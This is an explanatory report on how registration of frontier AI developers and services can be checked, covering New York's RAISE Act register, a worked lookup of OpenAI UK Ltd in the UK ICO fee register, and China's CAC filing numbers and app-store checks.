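# How frontier AI developers and deployers can be verified as registered with a regulator

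## What does registration mean for an AI developer or deployer?

Registration means filing required information with a public authority, which keeps it in an official list called a register. Governments have long registered companies, land, cars and medical devices, and a few, including New York and China, now register the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models or the services that run on them. Regulators, customers and intermediaries (businesses between developer and user, such as cloud providers, app stores and resellers) may want to confirm that a company has registered, that its entry is still valid and that the entry covers the model in use.

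New York's rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The law counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, that total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. A developer trains a model or has someone train it, while a deployer puts a model into use or offers a service built on it, and may never have trained one.

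A bank that adds a chatbot to its website is usually a deployer. It can use a model through an API, a connection that sends each request to a model on someone else's computers and returns the answer, but then it has to trust the provider about which model answered. It can instead use a model with open weights, whose developer has published the parameters (the numbers that training produced) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The bank then has its own copy of the model, but the developer and the regulator may not know that the bank has it.

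### Companies, models and services

A register can have one entry for each company, each model, or each deployed system that people can use. New York's register lists companies, and covers only the largest frontier developers. China comes closest to registering deployed systems. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) notes that China has registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots.

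One company may have dozens of models, and thousands of services may use one model, so a register entry for a company, model or service gives little information about the other two. The US Food and Drug Administration handles this problem for medical devices by having manufacturers register their establishments and also list each device.

Even a register of models may not track every model separately. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers group models into families and maintain information only for the most capable models on each measurable dimension. This would reduce paperwork, but a customer using a smaller model from the same family might find no up-to-date record of it.

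### Registration is not a licence

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a licensing scheme in which a developer would need permission to release a frontier model widely and would get it only by demonstrating compliance with safety standards, much as a drug company must complete testing before it sells a drug. The paper treats licensing as justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where other approaches appear inadequate. Registration as Hadfield proposes it requires only disclosure, without setting standards or requiring particular tests. A valid entry therefore shows that someone filed, not that an official judged the model safe, and a company that presents its registration as official approval is misusing it.

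Registration is closer to a licence, even where entry is automatic, if nobody may sell a model without it and the state can suspend it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration, which, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, effectively ends public trading in its shares. Hadfield wants the same kind of power over AI models, so that suspending a registration could quickly halt a model's use.

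Notifying an authority is a smaller step than registering, because the company reports one event or fact and the authority doesn't have to compile a list. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which the Trump administration repealed in January 2025, required developers to tell the federal government when they were training a model above a certain size. Reports of safety incidents are also notifications.

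Publishing a safety document also differs from registering, because the document is for the public and need not involve an authority. Publication has become the more common duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and finds four measures in all of them, none of which is registration: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. New York imposes registration, publication and incident reporting as separate duties, so a safety framework on a company's website is not evidence that the company has registered.

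### Why register models at all

Hadfield argues that a government cannot regulate what it cannot see. She takes the term "legibility" from James Scott, who used it for what a state must be able to read about its own territory. Early states drew official maps of land plots and recorded who owed tax on each, because officials could not work from local custom. Registration makes people, companies and products legible by requiring that an agency know about them before they can legally take part in a jurisdiction.

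Regulators could understand older AI fairly easily. A credit-scoring tool, for example, did one job inside a bank they already supervised. Hadfield argues that the large language models that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022 changed this. They are general-purpose, so a list of approved uses cannot capture what people will do with them. Scientists have a poor understanding of why they work or what a larger version will be able to do. Companies keep the most advanced ones as trade secrets, so outside researchers cannot buy one and take it apart as they could a car.

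In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register for the most advanced models, beginning just above GPT-4, then the largest available. They chose that threshold because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond it, and did not mean it as an estimate of where danger starts. Developers would disclose the amount of computing power and data used, the data's sources, the number of parameters, the tests run, and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks. They would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent filings.

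Anderljung and colleagues made a similar case the same year. They proposed three building blocks for regulation: registration and reporting, safety standards, and ways to enforce those standards. They argued that regulators who lack information pick the wrong targets or write rules that backfire. Some of the paper's 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though contributors did not necessarily agree with every claim. According to CSIS, OpenAI itself openly advocated licensing at the time. Washington has since moved away from mandatory rules. The federal framework of June 2026 for government access to models before release is voluntary, and the lawyer Jonathan Tam reports in *United States* that mandatory proposals in Congress have yet to become law.

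The case for registration so far rests mostly on analogy. Regulators of drugs, chemicals and securities rely on registers, so regulators of AI probably need one. That seems reasonable, but its support is narrower than one might assume from the number of papers, because Hadfield also co-wrote McKernon and colleagues' proposal and contributed to the 2023 paper.

### Cost and secrecy

Developers can object that registration takes time and exposes their secrets. Anderljung and colleagues favoured regulation but worried that a heavy regime would slow innovation, including safety research, and strengthen incumbents against firms with fewer resources. A filing may also describe training data, model size and known weaknesses, which a competitor or a hostile government would want to know.

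Several proposals would limit what developers must disclose and who can see it. Hadfield would have developers disclose what a well-run company should already know about its own model, and only to the government, as with a tax return. McKernon and colleagues also want a minimal register that consists mainly of existing information. To limit leaks, Anderljung and colleagues recommended strong information security, storing only what is clearly necessary, and giving access to only a few staff.

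The reply is fairly convincing on cost, since a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model can afford to register. But "minimal" understates the work involved. McKernon and colleagues list eleven headings, including hardware, security standards, test results and monitoring after release, and developers would have to revisit each entry twice a year.

If only the government can read the register, customers cannot look anything up in it. Hadfield's plan has this problem, because she also wants commercial buyers to verify a model's registration. The obvious solution is to split each entry, making a few identifying fields public and keeping the rest closed.

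### Four questions for any check

A full verification has to answer four questions, whatever the register.

1. **Is this party on the register, and is its entry current?** A status check answers this: a query that shows whether a registration is current, expired, suspended or withdrawn.
2. **Is it the party it claims to be?** Company names can be nearly identical, and anyone can copy a registration identifier (the unique number or code that the register gives to a company, model or service) onto a website.
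3. **Is the model in use the one in the register entry?** This is the question of model identity. It is hard because developers update models often and users mostly see only the answers.
4. **Who is missing?** This is the question of completeness, whether everyone who must register has done so. Looking up one company cannot answer it.

### A worked lookup: OpenAI in the United Kingdom

The UK's data protection fee register is public, includes an OpenAI company, and is large enough to have well-known faults, though it is not an AI register. Under 2018 regulations, organisations that handle personal information electronically must register with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and pay an annual fee unless they are exempt, as the notice *Do you need to pay the ICO data protection fee?* explains.

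The ICO's *Openai UK Ltd* entry lists the reference ZB625491, a registration date of 10 November 2023, an expiry date of 9 November 2026, payment tier 2 and an address at 50 Broadway, London. The ICO's *Data Protection Registration Certificate* for the company has the same reference and dates. The fee is annual, so an expiry date three years after registration implies that the company had renewed twice.

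Whether it renewed again in November 2026 is unconfirmed. Only the live register can settle this. Copies of the entry and certificate from before the expiry date cannot, nor can a PDF certificate that a supplier sends to a customer. Anyone can search the register for ZB625491 and read the expiry date, or download the whole list, which is updated daily according to the ICO's *Download the register*. If a new registrant is missing from the register for a day or two, that proves little, since new registrations take two working days to become available according to the ICO's *Download your registration certificate*.

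The entry has no company number, so linking it to a legal entity requires a second register. Companies House, which registers UK companies, lists OpenAI UK Ltd under number 14367667, and its 2024 records include a director's address that matches the one in the fee register. OpenAI's *Employee Data Privacy/Fair Processing Notice* gives the same company number but a different address, in St James's Square, so it is better to match on numbers where a register provides them. Together, these records make it very likely that the entry belongs to the real OpenAI subsidiary, but they don't show that a website or salesperson quoting ZB625491 is connected to that company.

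Readers can easily infer too much from an entry, even when they have found the right company. The employee notice names OpenAI UK Ltd as the controller of its staff's personal data, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use them. But for people in the UK who used ChatGPT, OpenAI (2024) named OpenAI OpCo, LLC, of San Francisco as controller, so a customer checking on ChatGPT under those terms would have been wrong to look up OpenAI UK Ltd. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) has since replaced that text, so the arrangement may have changed.

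OpenAI UK Ltd's entry contains nothing about models because the ICO register has no field for them. The ICO collects staff numbers and turnover as well as names and addresses, but it publishes only the name and address, the reference, the fee tier, the dates, any trading names and contact details for a data protection officer. A confidential AI register would need the same split between public and closed fields. The ICO's own entry, under *Information Commissioner*, lists six other names and a data protection officer. OpenAI UK Ltd's lists neither, so the name ChatGPT does not appear in it. The entry proves that a company of this name paid a data protection fee for a stated period. It does not show whether that company trained a frontier model, which version its customers are using or whether anyone tested it.

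The fee register's greatest weakness is that it is incomplete. In a July 2025 procurement notice, the ICO (2025) put the register at just over 1.2 million organisations and estimated that up to 2 million more fell within its scope but had not registered, at a cost of about £75 million in fees. The 2 million figure is an upper limit, and exemptions make it uncertain, but the missing organisations may well outnumber the registered ones. The ICO had already more than doubled the register since 2018, largely by contacting firms it found through Companies House and similar sources, though small firms in particular tended not to respond to its letters. Frontier AI developers are far fewer and harder to overlook, but a regulator searching for unregistered ones would still need an outside list to check against its register, and company records do not show who has trained a large model.

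## How can anyone tell whether a developer has registered in New York?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires New York State to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed with it. The simplest check will be to look for the company's name on that list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. A name on the list will be good evidence that the company filed at some point, weaker evidence that the filing is still current, and no evidence of which model a customer is using.

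### What a developer has to file

The legal basis for the register is section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, published in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The section prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, wholly or partly in New York, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of supervision. Because the ban covers development, a company that trains its model in the state may have to file before it has a product to sell.

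The statement gives the developer's identity, every name under which it does business, its main address, any New York offices, and three contacts for government inquiries. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer need only name owners of 50% or more, and few listed companies have any.

Section 1428 does not require the developer to name its models. However, the statement must also contain whatever else the supervising office requires, so the office could require a list of models without a new law.

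A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the model's ownership or something material in the statement changes. A new 5% shareholder could plausibly count as a material change, so the statement of a private AI company that raises money often might go out of date within months. The section doesn't specify how many days a developer has to make the update.

The Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will recover the costs of the scheme from large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The section doesn't define the shares, so it is unclear whether a company with ten times the revenue would pay ten times as much. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the state's budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million. Assuming eight developers and an equal split, each would pay $1.3 million, though part of the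 budget is for computer systems that the state should only have to build once.

### The portal and the two enforcers

DFS opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. According to the National Law Review, a developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submits the disclosure. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use the portal by 1 January, but does not show that either has done so. It is unconfirmed whether anyone had filed by early December.

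The office behind the portal, DFS's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is very new. Its first full-time hire, in September 2026, was Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, who came from a compliance technology company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DFS staff with experience in technology regulation and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and the state planned further hires (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*).

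A separate team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, will bring court cases. Attorney General Letitia James announced it on 17 November, when it was still hiring, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that James's office has encouraged people who work in AI to come forward as whistleblowers. This could help with registration too, since an employee may know about a large training run that outsiders can't see.

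### Who has to register

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires only a fairly small group of companies to file. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to do so. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had combined revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The model must also be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

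The revenue test leaves out some companies that a safety regulator might want to know about. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model without having to file, because investment isn't revenue. The test also applies anew each year, so a company can start or stop being covered on 1 January even if its models haven't changed.

The Act is unclear about whether a business that only deploys someone else's model needs a current disclosure. Subdivision 1 of section 1428 requires large frontier developers to file. Subdivision 5, which sets the penalty, applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. The Act never defines a large frontier model. Its definition of "deploy" is broad, and covers letting outsiders use, alter or copy a frontier model or build it into other software. A bank that puts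 a chatbot on its website for customers arguably does that.

The much better reading of subdivision 5 is that it does not penalise the bank, although it could seem to when read alone. It penalises the lack of a disclosure filed "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The bank has trained no models, so it has nothing to file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) takes a similar view of the definitions, concluding that companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. DIGIT has the power to make rules and could usefully remove the doubt.

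It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes a model must register. Suppose the bank takes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and spends another 10²² adapting it to banking. Since fine-tuning counts towards a model's total, the adapted model may well be a frontier model. But whether someone is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power that *person* has used, and the bank has used only a ten-thousandth of the threshold. On that reading, the bank still has no duty to register. The National Law Review, however, advises that fine-tuning and material modifications need closer assessment.

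A similar problem arises if a company buys a finished frontier model outright. The sale triggers a renewal of the disclosure statement, but the buyer may not count as a developer because it didn't train the model. The text is unclear about who would then have to file.

The Act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, the state's public-private computing partnership. It appears not to cover government bodies, because its definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization".

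### Using the list

A hospital in Buffalo that buys an AI assistant in 2027 might want to know whether the model's developer has registered. The Act does not require the hospital to check. To do so, it needs the developer's legal name, which may differ from both the product's name and the name of the company on the contract.

Section 1428 requires only a list of developers "who have filed disclosure statements". It doesn't require the filing or renewal dates, so a company could remain on the list after its statement has lapsed, because it did once file one. The UK fee register does show an expiry date. Section 1428 also sets no deadline for publishing the list and no schedule for updating it. DIGIT could print both dates beside each name, and it should, because readers can't use a list without them to check whether a registration is current.

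The list also has no registration identifier that a supplier could quote and a customer could look up. Customers will have to rely on names, which is tolerable when there are few entries but awkward for corporate groups with several similarly named companies. Trading names would help, and DIGIT could probably publish them, because the section keeps only contact details off the list. That exception would hardly be necessary if the list could contain only company names.

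To connect a listed developer to a model, the hospital has to look beyond the state's list to the developer's transparency reports. A frontier developer must publish one on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Finding the developer on the state's list and the model in one of these reports is probably the best check that the Act allows. The hospital still has to trust the developer that the model it is using is the one in the report, and the report doesn't have to include a version number.

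A missing name is much harder to interpret than a listed one, because the company may be breaking the law or the law may not apply to it.

| Possible reason for a missing name | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The developer should have filed and did not | DIGIT's own records, once the other reasons are ruled out |
| Its statement is under another company name | The names in the disclosure statement |
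| Group revenue was $500 million or less | Accounts for the developer and its affiliates, often private |
| Training stayed at or below 10²⁶ operations | Training records, usually secret |
| The company only deploys another developer's model | Its contract with the developer |
| The model has no connection with New York | Records of where it was trained and who can use it |

California's law can help identify companies missing from New York's list. Mondaq notes that it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as New York's. It also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so a company that publishes one to comply has in effect conceded that it meets New York's size thresholds. If that company is not on New York's list, the main remaining question is whether its model is developed, deployed or operating in the state, as a chatbot that anyone can use online almost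 certainly is. Some developers publish frameworks voluntarily, so this inference works only if the company states why it published.

New York's own transparency reports help in the same way. All frontier developers must publish them, whatever their revenue, so a company that publishes one under the Act has acknowledged that it trained a frontier model. Neither method would catch a developer that discloses nothing anywhere, so a regulator would need an independent way to estimate whether training a model took more than 10²⁶ operations.

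A journalist or customer may also be able to request a developer's disclosure statement under New York's Freedom of Information Law and read the date on it. The Act exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from that law, but not disclosure statements. DFS might withhold parts of a statement under the law's general exceptions for trade secrets and personal privacy.

### What happens to a developer that doesn't file

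DIGIT can impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day without a required disclosure, after giving notice and holding a hearing. It can also recover the developer's unpaid share of the costs. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, which is about 0.07% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for counting as large, and about 0.0007% for one with revenue of $50 billion.

The fine is a weak deterrent. In the illustration above, where eight developers pay $1.3 million each, it would be less than a third of the fee. An unregistered developer still owes the fee, but if DIGIT never found it, it would pay neither the fee nor the fine.

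The Attorney General can seek much larger penalties under section 1427, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes certain false statements about risk or breaks its own safety framework. Press reports tend to mention these penalties alongside the duty to register, but it is uncertain whether they cover a failure to register.

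There is a decent argument that the Act's larger penalty also applies to developers that do not file a disclosure statement. Sending the statement through an online portal is transmitting a document in the ordinary sense. Section 1427 covers documents required anywhere in the Act, and section 1428 expressly adds its daily fine to any other penalty available. But the Act uses "publish" for safety frameworks, "transmit" for risk summaries and "file" for disclosure statements, and courts often assume that different words in a law mean different things. Legislators also wrote a specific penalty for not filing, which would matter little if the larger one applied as well. A court could go either way, and $1,000 a day is the only figure that clearly applies. Infobae reported that New York can act against companies that do not register, but a state spokeswoman gave no details of how it would do so.

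Stopping an unregistered developer from operating would be a stronger sanction. Section 1428 prohibits operation without a current statement, but it gives DIGIT no express power to block a model or suspend a registration, the power Hadfield considers central. The Attorney General might instead seek a court order under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, a general power against businesses that repeatedly break the law. This seems possible because the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies intact. Customers and competitors cannot sue, because the Act creates no private right of action.

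In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic are too visible to skip registration just to avoid a fee of this size. The harder case is a foreign developer with no New York office whose model New Yorkers can use online. Having its headquarters elsewhere does not exempt it, but collecting a fine from it could be difficult.

### Who checks that a statement is true

The Act doesn't require anyone to verify a disclosure statement before the developer's name goes on the list. DIGIT can penalise false information, but the $1,000-a-day penalty runs while the developer "fails to correct" it, so a company that files a false list of owners and corrects it promptly when challenged might pay nothing. The Attorney General's penalties for false statements might not apply either, since they concern catastrophic risk and compliance with the safety framework and do not mention ownership.

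New York has also created a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Testing a model also does not establish who owns its developer.

The United Kingdom has tried to solve this problem for ordinary companies. For most of its history, Companies House accepted filings with little checking, and fraudsters registered companies under false or stolen names. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar powers to question and reject filings, and made identity verification compulsory. New company directors have had to prove who they are since 18 November 2025, and existing directors had to do so over the next twelve months. People with significant control, broadly those with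 more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, must also verify their identity. Verification is done through an authorised agent or a government website that compares the person with an identity document such as a passport. Everyone who verifies receives a personal code to use in filings.

New York asks private developers about much smaller stakes, from 5%, but the Act requires no comparable proof of identity. The portal checks that a user has authority to act for the developer, which should make impersonation harder, although it is unclear how DIGIT tests that authority. UK-style verification would add some protection by proving that a named person is real, but it would not show that the person owns 6% of an AI company or that the filing includes every owner. Unlike Companies House, DIGIT will have few filings to examine, so an official could compare each one with corporate records and call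 the developer about anything that looks wrong.

### Other states and the threat from Washington

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. It relies on publication and reporting, and appears to have no equivalent of New York's section 1428. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires independent audits of compliance. An outsider would therefore examine at least some of what a developer claims, which addresses a weakness in New York's approach. It is less clear whether Illinois will also keep a list of developers.

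Federal law could override all three through pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Trump administration has pushed for this since December 2025, when an executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that certain state AI laws are pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. Privacy campaigners dispute that the executive branch can pre-empt state law by itself. Lawsuits can still have an effect without a ruling, as in Colorado, which replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while challenges from xAI and the Justice Department were undecided.

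Congress has clearer authority. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill does not name registration among those areas. A filing about ownership and addresses looks different from a disclosure about risk, so the register might survive even if the bill displaced New York's requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers would no doubt argue that registration is part of the same transparency scheme. The RAISE Act's severability clause would help the register because it preserves the rest of the act if a court strikes down one provision.

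The bill has since become less of a threat to state laws. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public. A duty to register that has no federal counterpart should count as more protective, but it is not settled who would decide that. At a panel on 1 December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia still objected to the proposal's three-year pre-emption provision, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

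Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. This makes a broad ban on state AI laws less likely from January, so the register will probably open on schedule. The more immediate risk is that DIGIT will publish only the list of names that section 1428 requires.

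## How do China's filing numbers let users and app stores check an AI service?

China gives each AI service on its register a number, unlike New York, which lists names without numbers. The company displays the number in its app or on its website, and anyone can look it up in lists that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, publishes online. A match is good evidence that the service went through the official procedure, but much weaker evidence of which model the service uses today.

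The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other government bodies. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. Article 17 requires services that have "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise society to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Measures don't define these phrases, but a chatbot that anyone can use plausibly fits them.

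The Measures put these duties on the "provider" of a service, including anyone who offers it through an API, so they cover many deployers as well as developers.

### Two kinds of filing and a local registration

Guangzhou's official guide to algorithm and model filing describes separately three procedures that companies can easily confuse. The oldest is algorithm filing (算法备案). According to a 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun, it began in March 2022 with algorithms such as those that recommend videos or rank search results, and rules on "deep synthesis" extended it in January 2023 to software that generates text, images, voices or video. Both the company that runs a service and the company that supplies its underlying technology must file (Han Kun, 2023).

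To file an algorithm, a company enters its name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and a self-assessment in a CAC online system. The filing is due within ten working days of the service's launch, so a new service can run legally for two weeks without an algorithm number.

The second procedure is the full filing of a generative AI service (备案), often called model filing, which comes before launch. The company applies to the provincial office of the CAC, and the national office makes the final decision and issues a filing number.

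The third is local registration (登记), for an app that directly calls a model someone else has already filed. A registered app receives an "online number" instead of a filing number. Article 17 mentions neither local registration nor online numbers. The CAC has described local registration in its notices listing filed services, so a company that read only the Measures could miss it.

Suppose a bank in Hangzhou adds a chatbot to its app by calling a filed model through an API. The model developer's filing doesn't cover the bank, though many companies in this position assume it does, according to Mondaq's business guide *企业AI备案了吗* ("Has the company filed its AI?"). Because the bank offers the chatbot to the public under its own name, it may need its own local registration. If only its employees could use the chatbot, the bank would generally need neither a filing nor a registration.

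The bank would probably need a full filing if it ran an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offered it to customers. Fine-tuning a filed model is harder to classify. Writing prompts or connecting the model to a database of the bank's documents doesn't usually change its filing status, but substantial retraining can. No public rule sets how much retraining is enough. The guide suggests looking at whether the model's weights changed, whether its abilities changed materially, and who controls the result.

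### What officials test first

Before applying for a full filing, the company assesses its own service and prepares a file. According to the Guangzhou guide, the file includes a safety assessment report, information on training data, the rules for labelling that data, the privacy policy, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also gives officials accounts they can use to question the model.

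The company applies its extra moderation to only some of these accounts. The guide doesn't explain why, but the likely purpose is to let testers compare the model's unfiltered output with what users would see. If a company relied entirely on a filter to block bad answers, testers should be able to tell from the unmoderated account.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company revises its paperwork or adjusts the model and tries again. If it passes, the CAC reviews the documents and the technology again, and a company that fails at that stage has to start a new filing. A company applying for local registration of an app doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report, since the underlying model should already have been assessed.

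Beijing had cut the average filing time to two months by February 2026, partly by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Although that is quick for a government review, it is slow for an industry where companies may update a model several times a year.

### Matching a number to the official list

According to Mondaq's guide, a live app should display the filed or registered AI service it uses, with the model's name and its filing number or online number, either prominently or on its product details page. The Guangzhou guide says only that companies *may* display the number, so a missing number doesn't prove that a service is unregistered.

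The CAC published its first list on 2 April 2024. DataGuidance's *China* reported that the list gave each model's name, filing company, territory and number. If the Hangzhou bank's chatbot used Alibaba's model Tongyi Qianwen, a customer might find the number ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 in the app. The customer would search for that number in the CAC's list and check that the model name and province matched, and that the filing company was the model's supposed supplier.

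This would confirm Alibaba's filing, but not the bank's registration. Any app can display the same number, whether or not it calls Tongyi Qianwen. The customer also needs the bank's own online number, and should check that the entry names the bank. Either number seems to satisfy the display rule as Mondaq describes it, but the rule would be more useful if it required both.

The filing numbers for iPhones sold in China can be matched to both a company and a product. In September 2026, Apple's records with the industry ministry gained three numbers, according to ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026): the Tongyi Qianwen number, Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 for Apple Intelligence, and Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 for another Alibaba model. The numbers appear for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, which support Apple Intelligence, but not for the ordinary iPhone 15,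 which doesn't. The CAC's July notice names Apple's Shanghai subsidiary as the company that filed Apple Intelligence and lists Apple phones as the device.

Each filing number consists of a place, a name in Roman letters and some digits that begin with what looks like a date. This can't be relied on as the date of approval. Apple's digits appear to give 16 June 2025, but etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) reports that Apple completed its filing on 8 July 2026, almost 13 months later. The earlier date may be when Apple applied, though this is unconfirmed.

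Organisations that build on someone else's model can ask for the same details. Peking University's registration form for AI projects asks any team that fine-tunes an existing model whether the original has been filed and, if so, by whom, when and under what number. These questions take a few minutes to answer, but the answers protect the university only if somebody looks up the number.

News that a Chinese developer has "registered" may also refer to a different system. In October 2026 DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration procedures for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Those procedures relate to the commerce ministry's proposed export controls on AI technology, and completing them doesn't count as filing with the CAC.

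### What app stores check

App stores have separate duties on filing and labels. The deep synthesis rules that took effect in January 2023 require stores to check whether an app that generates content has completed its security assessment and filing. A store must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules, or warn their developers.

The CAC later issued labelling measures, in March 2025, which have been in force since 1 September that year. They require AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, as Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* explains. When an app store reviews an app, Article 7 requires it to ask whether the app generates content with AI and, if so, to verify the developer's labelling materials. The article doesn't require the store to check a filing number, so an unregistered app could still pass this review.

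The best-known removal of AI apps happened before most of this system existed. In July 2023, a store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, citing missing licences, according to Han Kun's 2023 note. Press reports at the time identified the store as Apple's and the licence as one from the industry ministry. The Interim Measures took effect only in August, so Apple could not have been looking for filings under them. It demanded a permit to operate, which the Measures treat separately from filing. The removals show that a store can enforce a government requirement very quickly, but they are poor evidence that stores check filing numbers.

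Huawei added a special review of filing and labelling to its app store in 2026, according to a July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. It did so during a CAC campaign, more than three years after the duty to check filings took effect. This timing suggests its earlier reviews were less thorough, and other stores may have had the same problem.

An app store can make this check better than a user can, because it already knows the developer's legal name and can demand documents before listing the app. But most AI apps send their requests to a server, and the developer can switch that server to an unfiled model any time after approval without submitting a new version of the app.

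### How many services are on the lists

In November, ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reported the latest figures, 1,245 filed services and 955 locally registered apps or functions. The lists have grown quickly. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gave the total for March 2025, which already included DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gave the totals for the end of that year.

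| Date | Filed services | Locally registered apps or functions |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while filings rose by two-thirds. This is to be expected as more businesses build on existing models, although enforcement probably also pushed some apps to register late.

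These totals don't count models or companies, as ABC Color points out, since one company can file several services. They probably don't count services in operation either. In September and October the CAC added 133 filings and 224 registrations, and its totals rose by exactly those amounts, so either no service left the lists or the CAC doesn't subtract the ones that do. The Interim Measures require companies to cancel a filing when appropriate, but users and app stores can check for a cancellation only if the list shows it. The first list had no field for status or expiry date.

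The lists are still useful to outsiders. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* recommends the registration data to investors and policymakers as a source on China's AI industry. Anyone can also check whether a popular AI app is listed. If it isn't, the app may be breaking the rules, or it may be listed under its operator's legal name or a different product name.

### Enforcement against unregistered services

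The CAC has targeted missing filings in national campaigns in 2025 and 2026. The first phase of the 2025 campaign covered unfiled models, among other problems. In Shanghai, officials directed 15 large platforms, including the video site Bilibili and the shopping site Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products, tools for cloning faces or voices without permission, and advertising for both. By June 2025, platforms in the city had removed more than 820,000 pieces of content and taken over 2,700 AI agents offline, according to Mondaq's review of 2025. The review also found that penalties nationwide mostly concerned content safety or missing filings and registrations.

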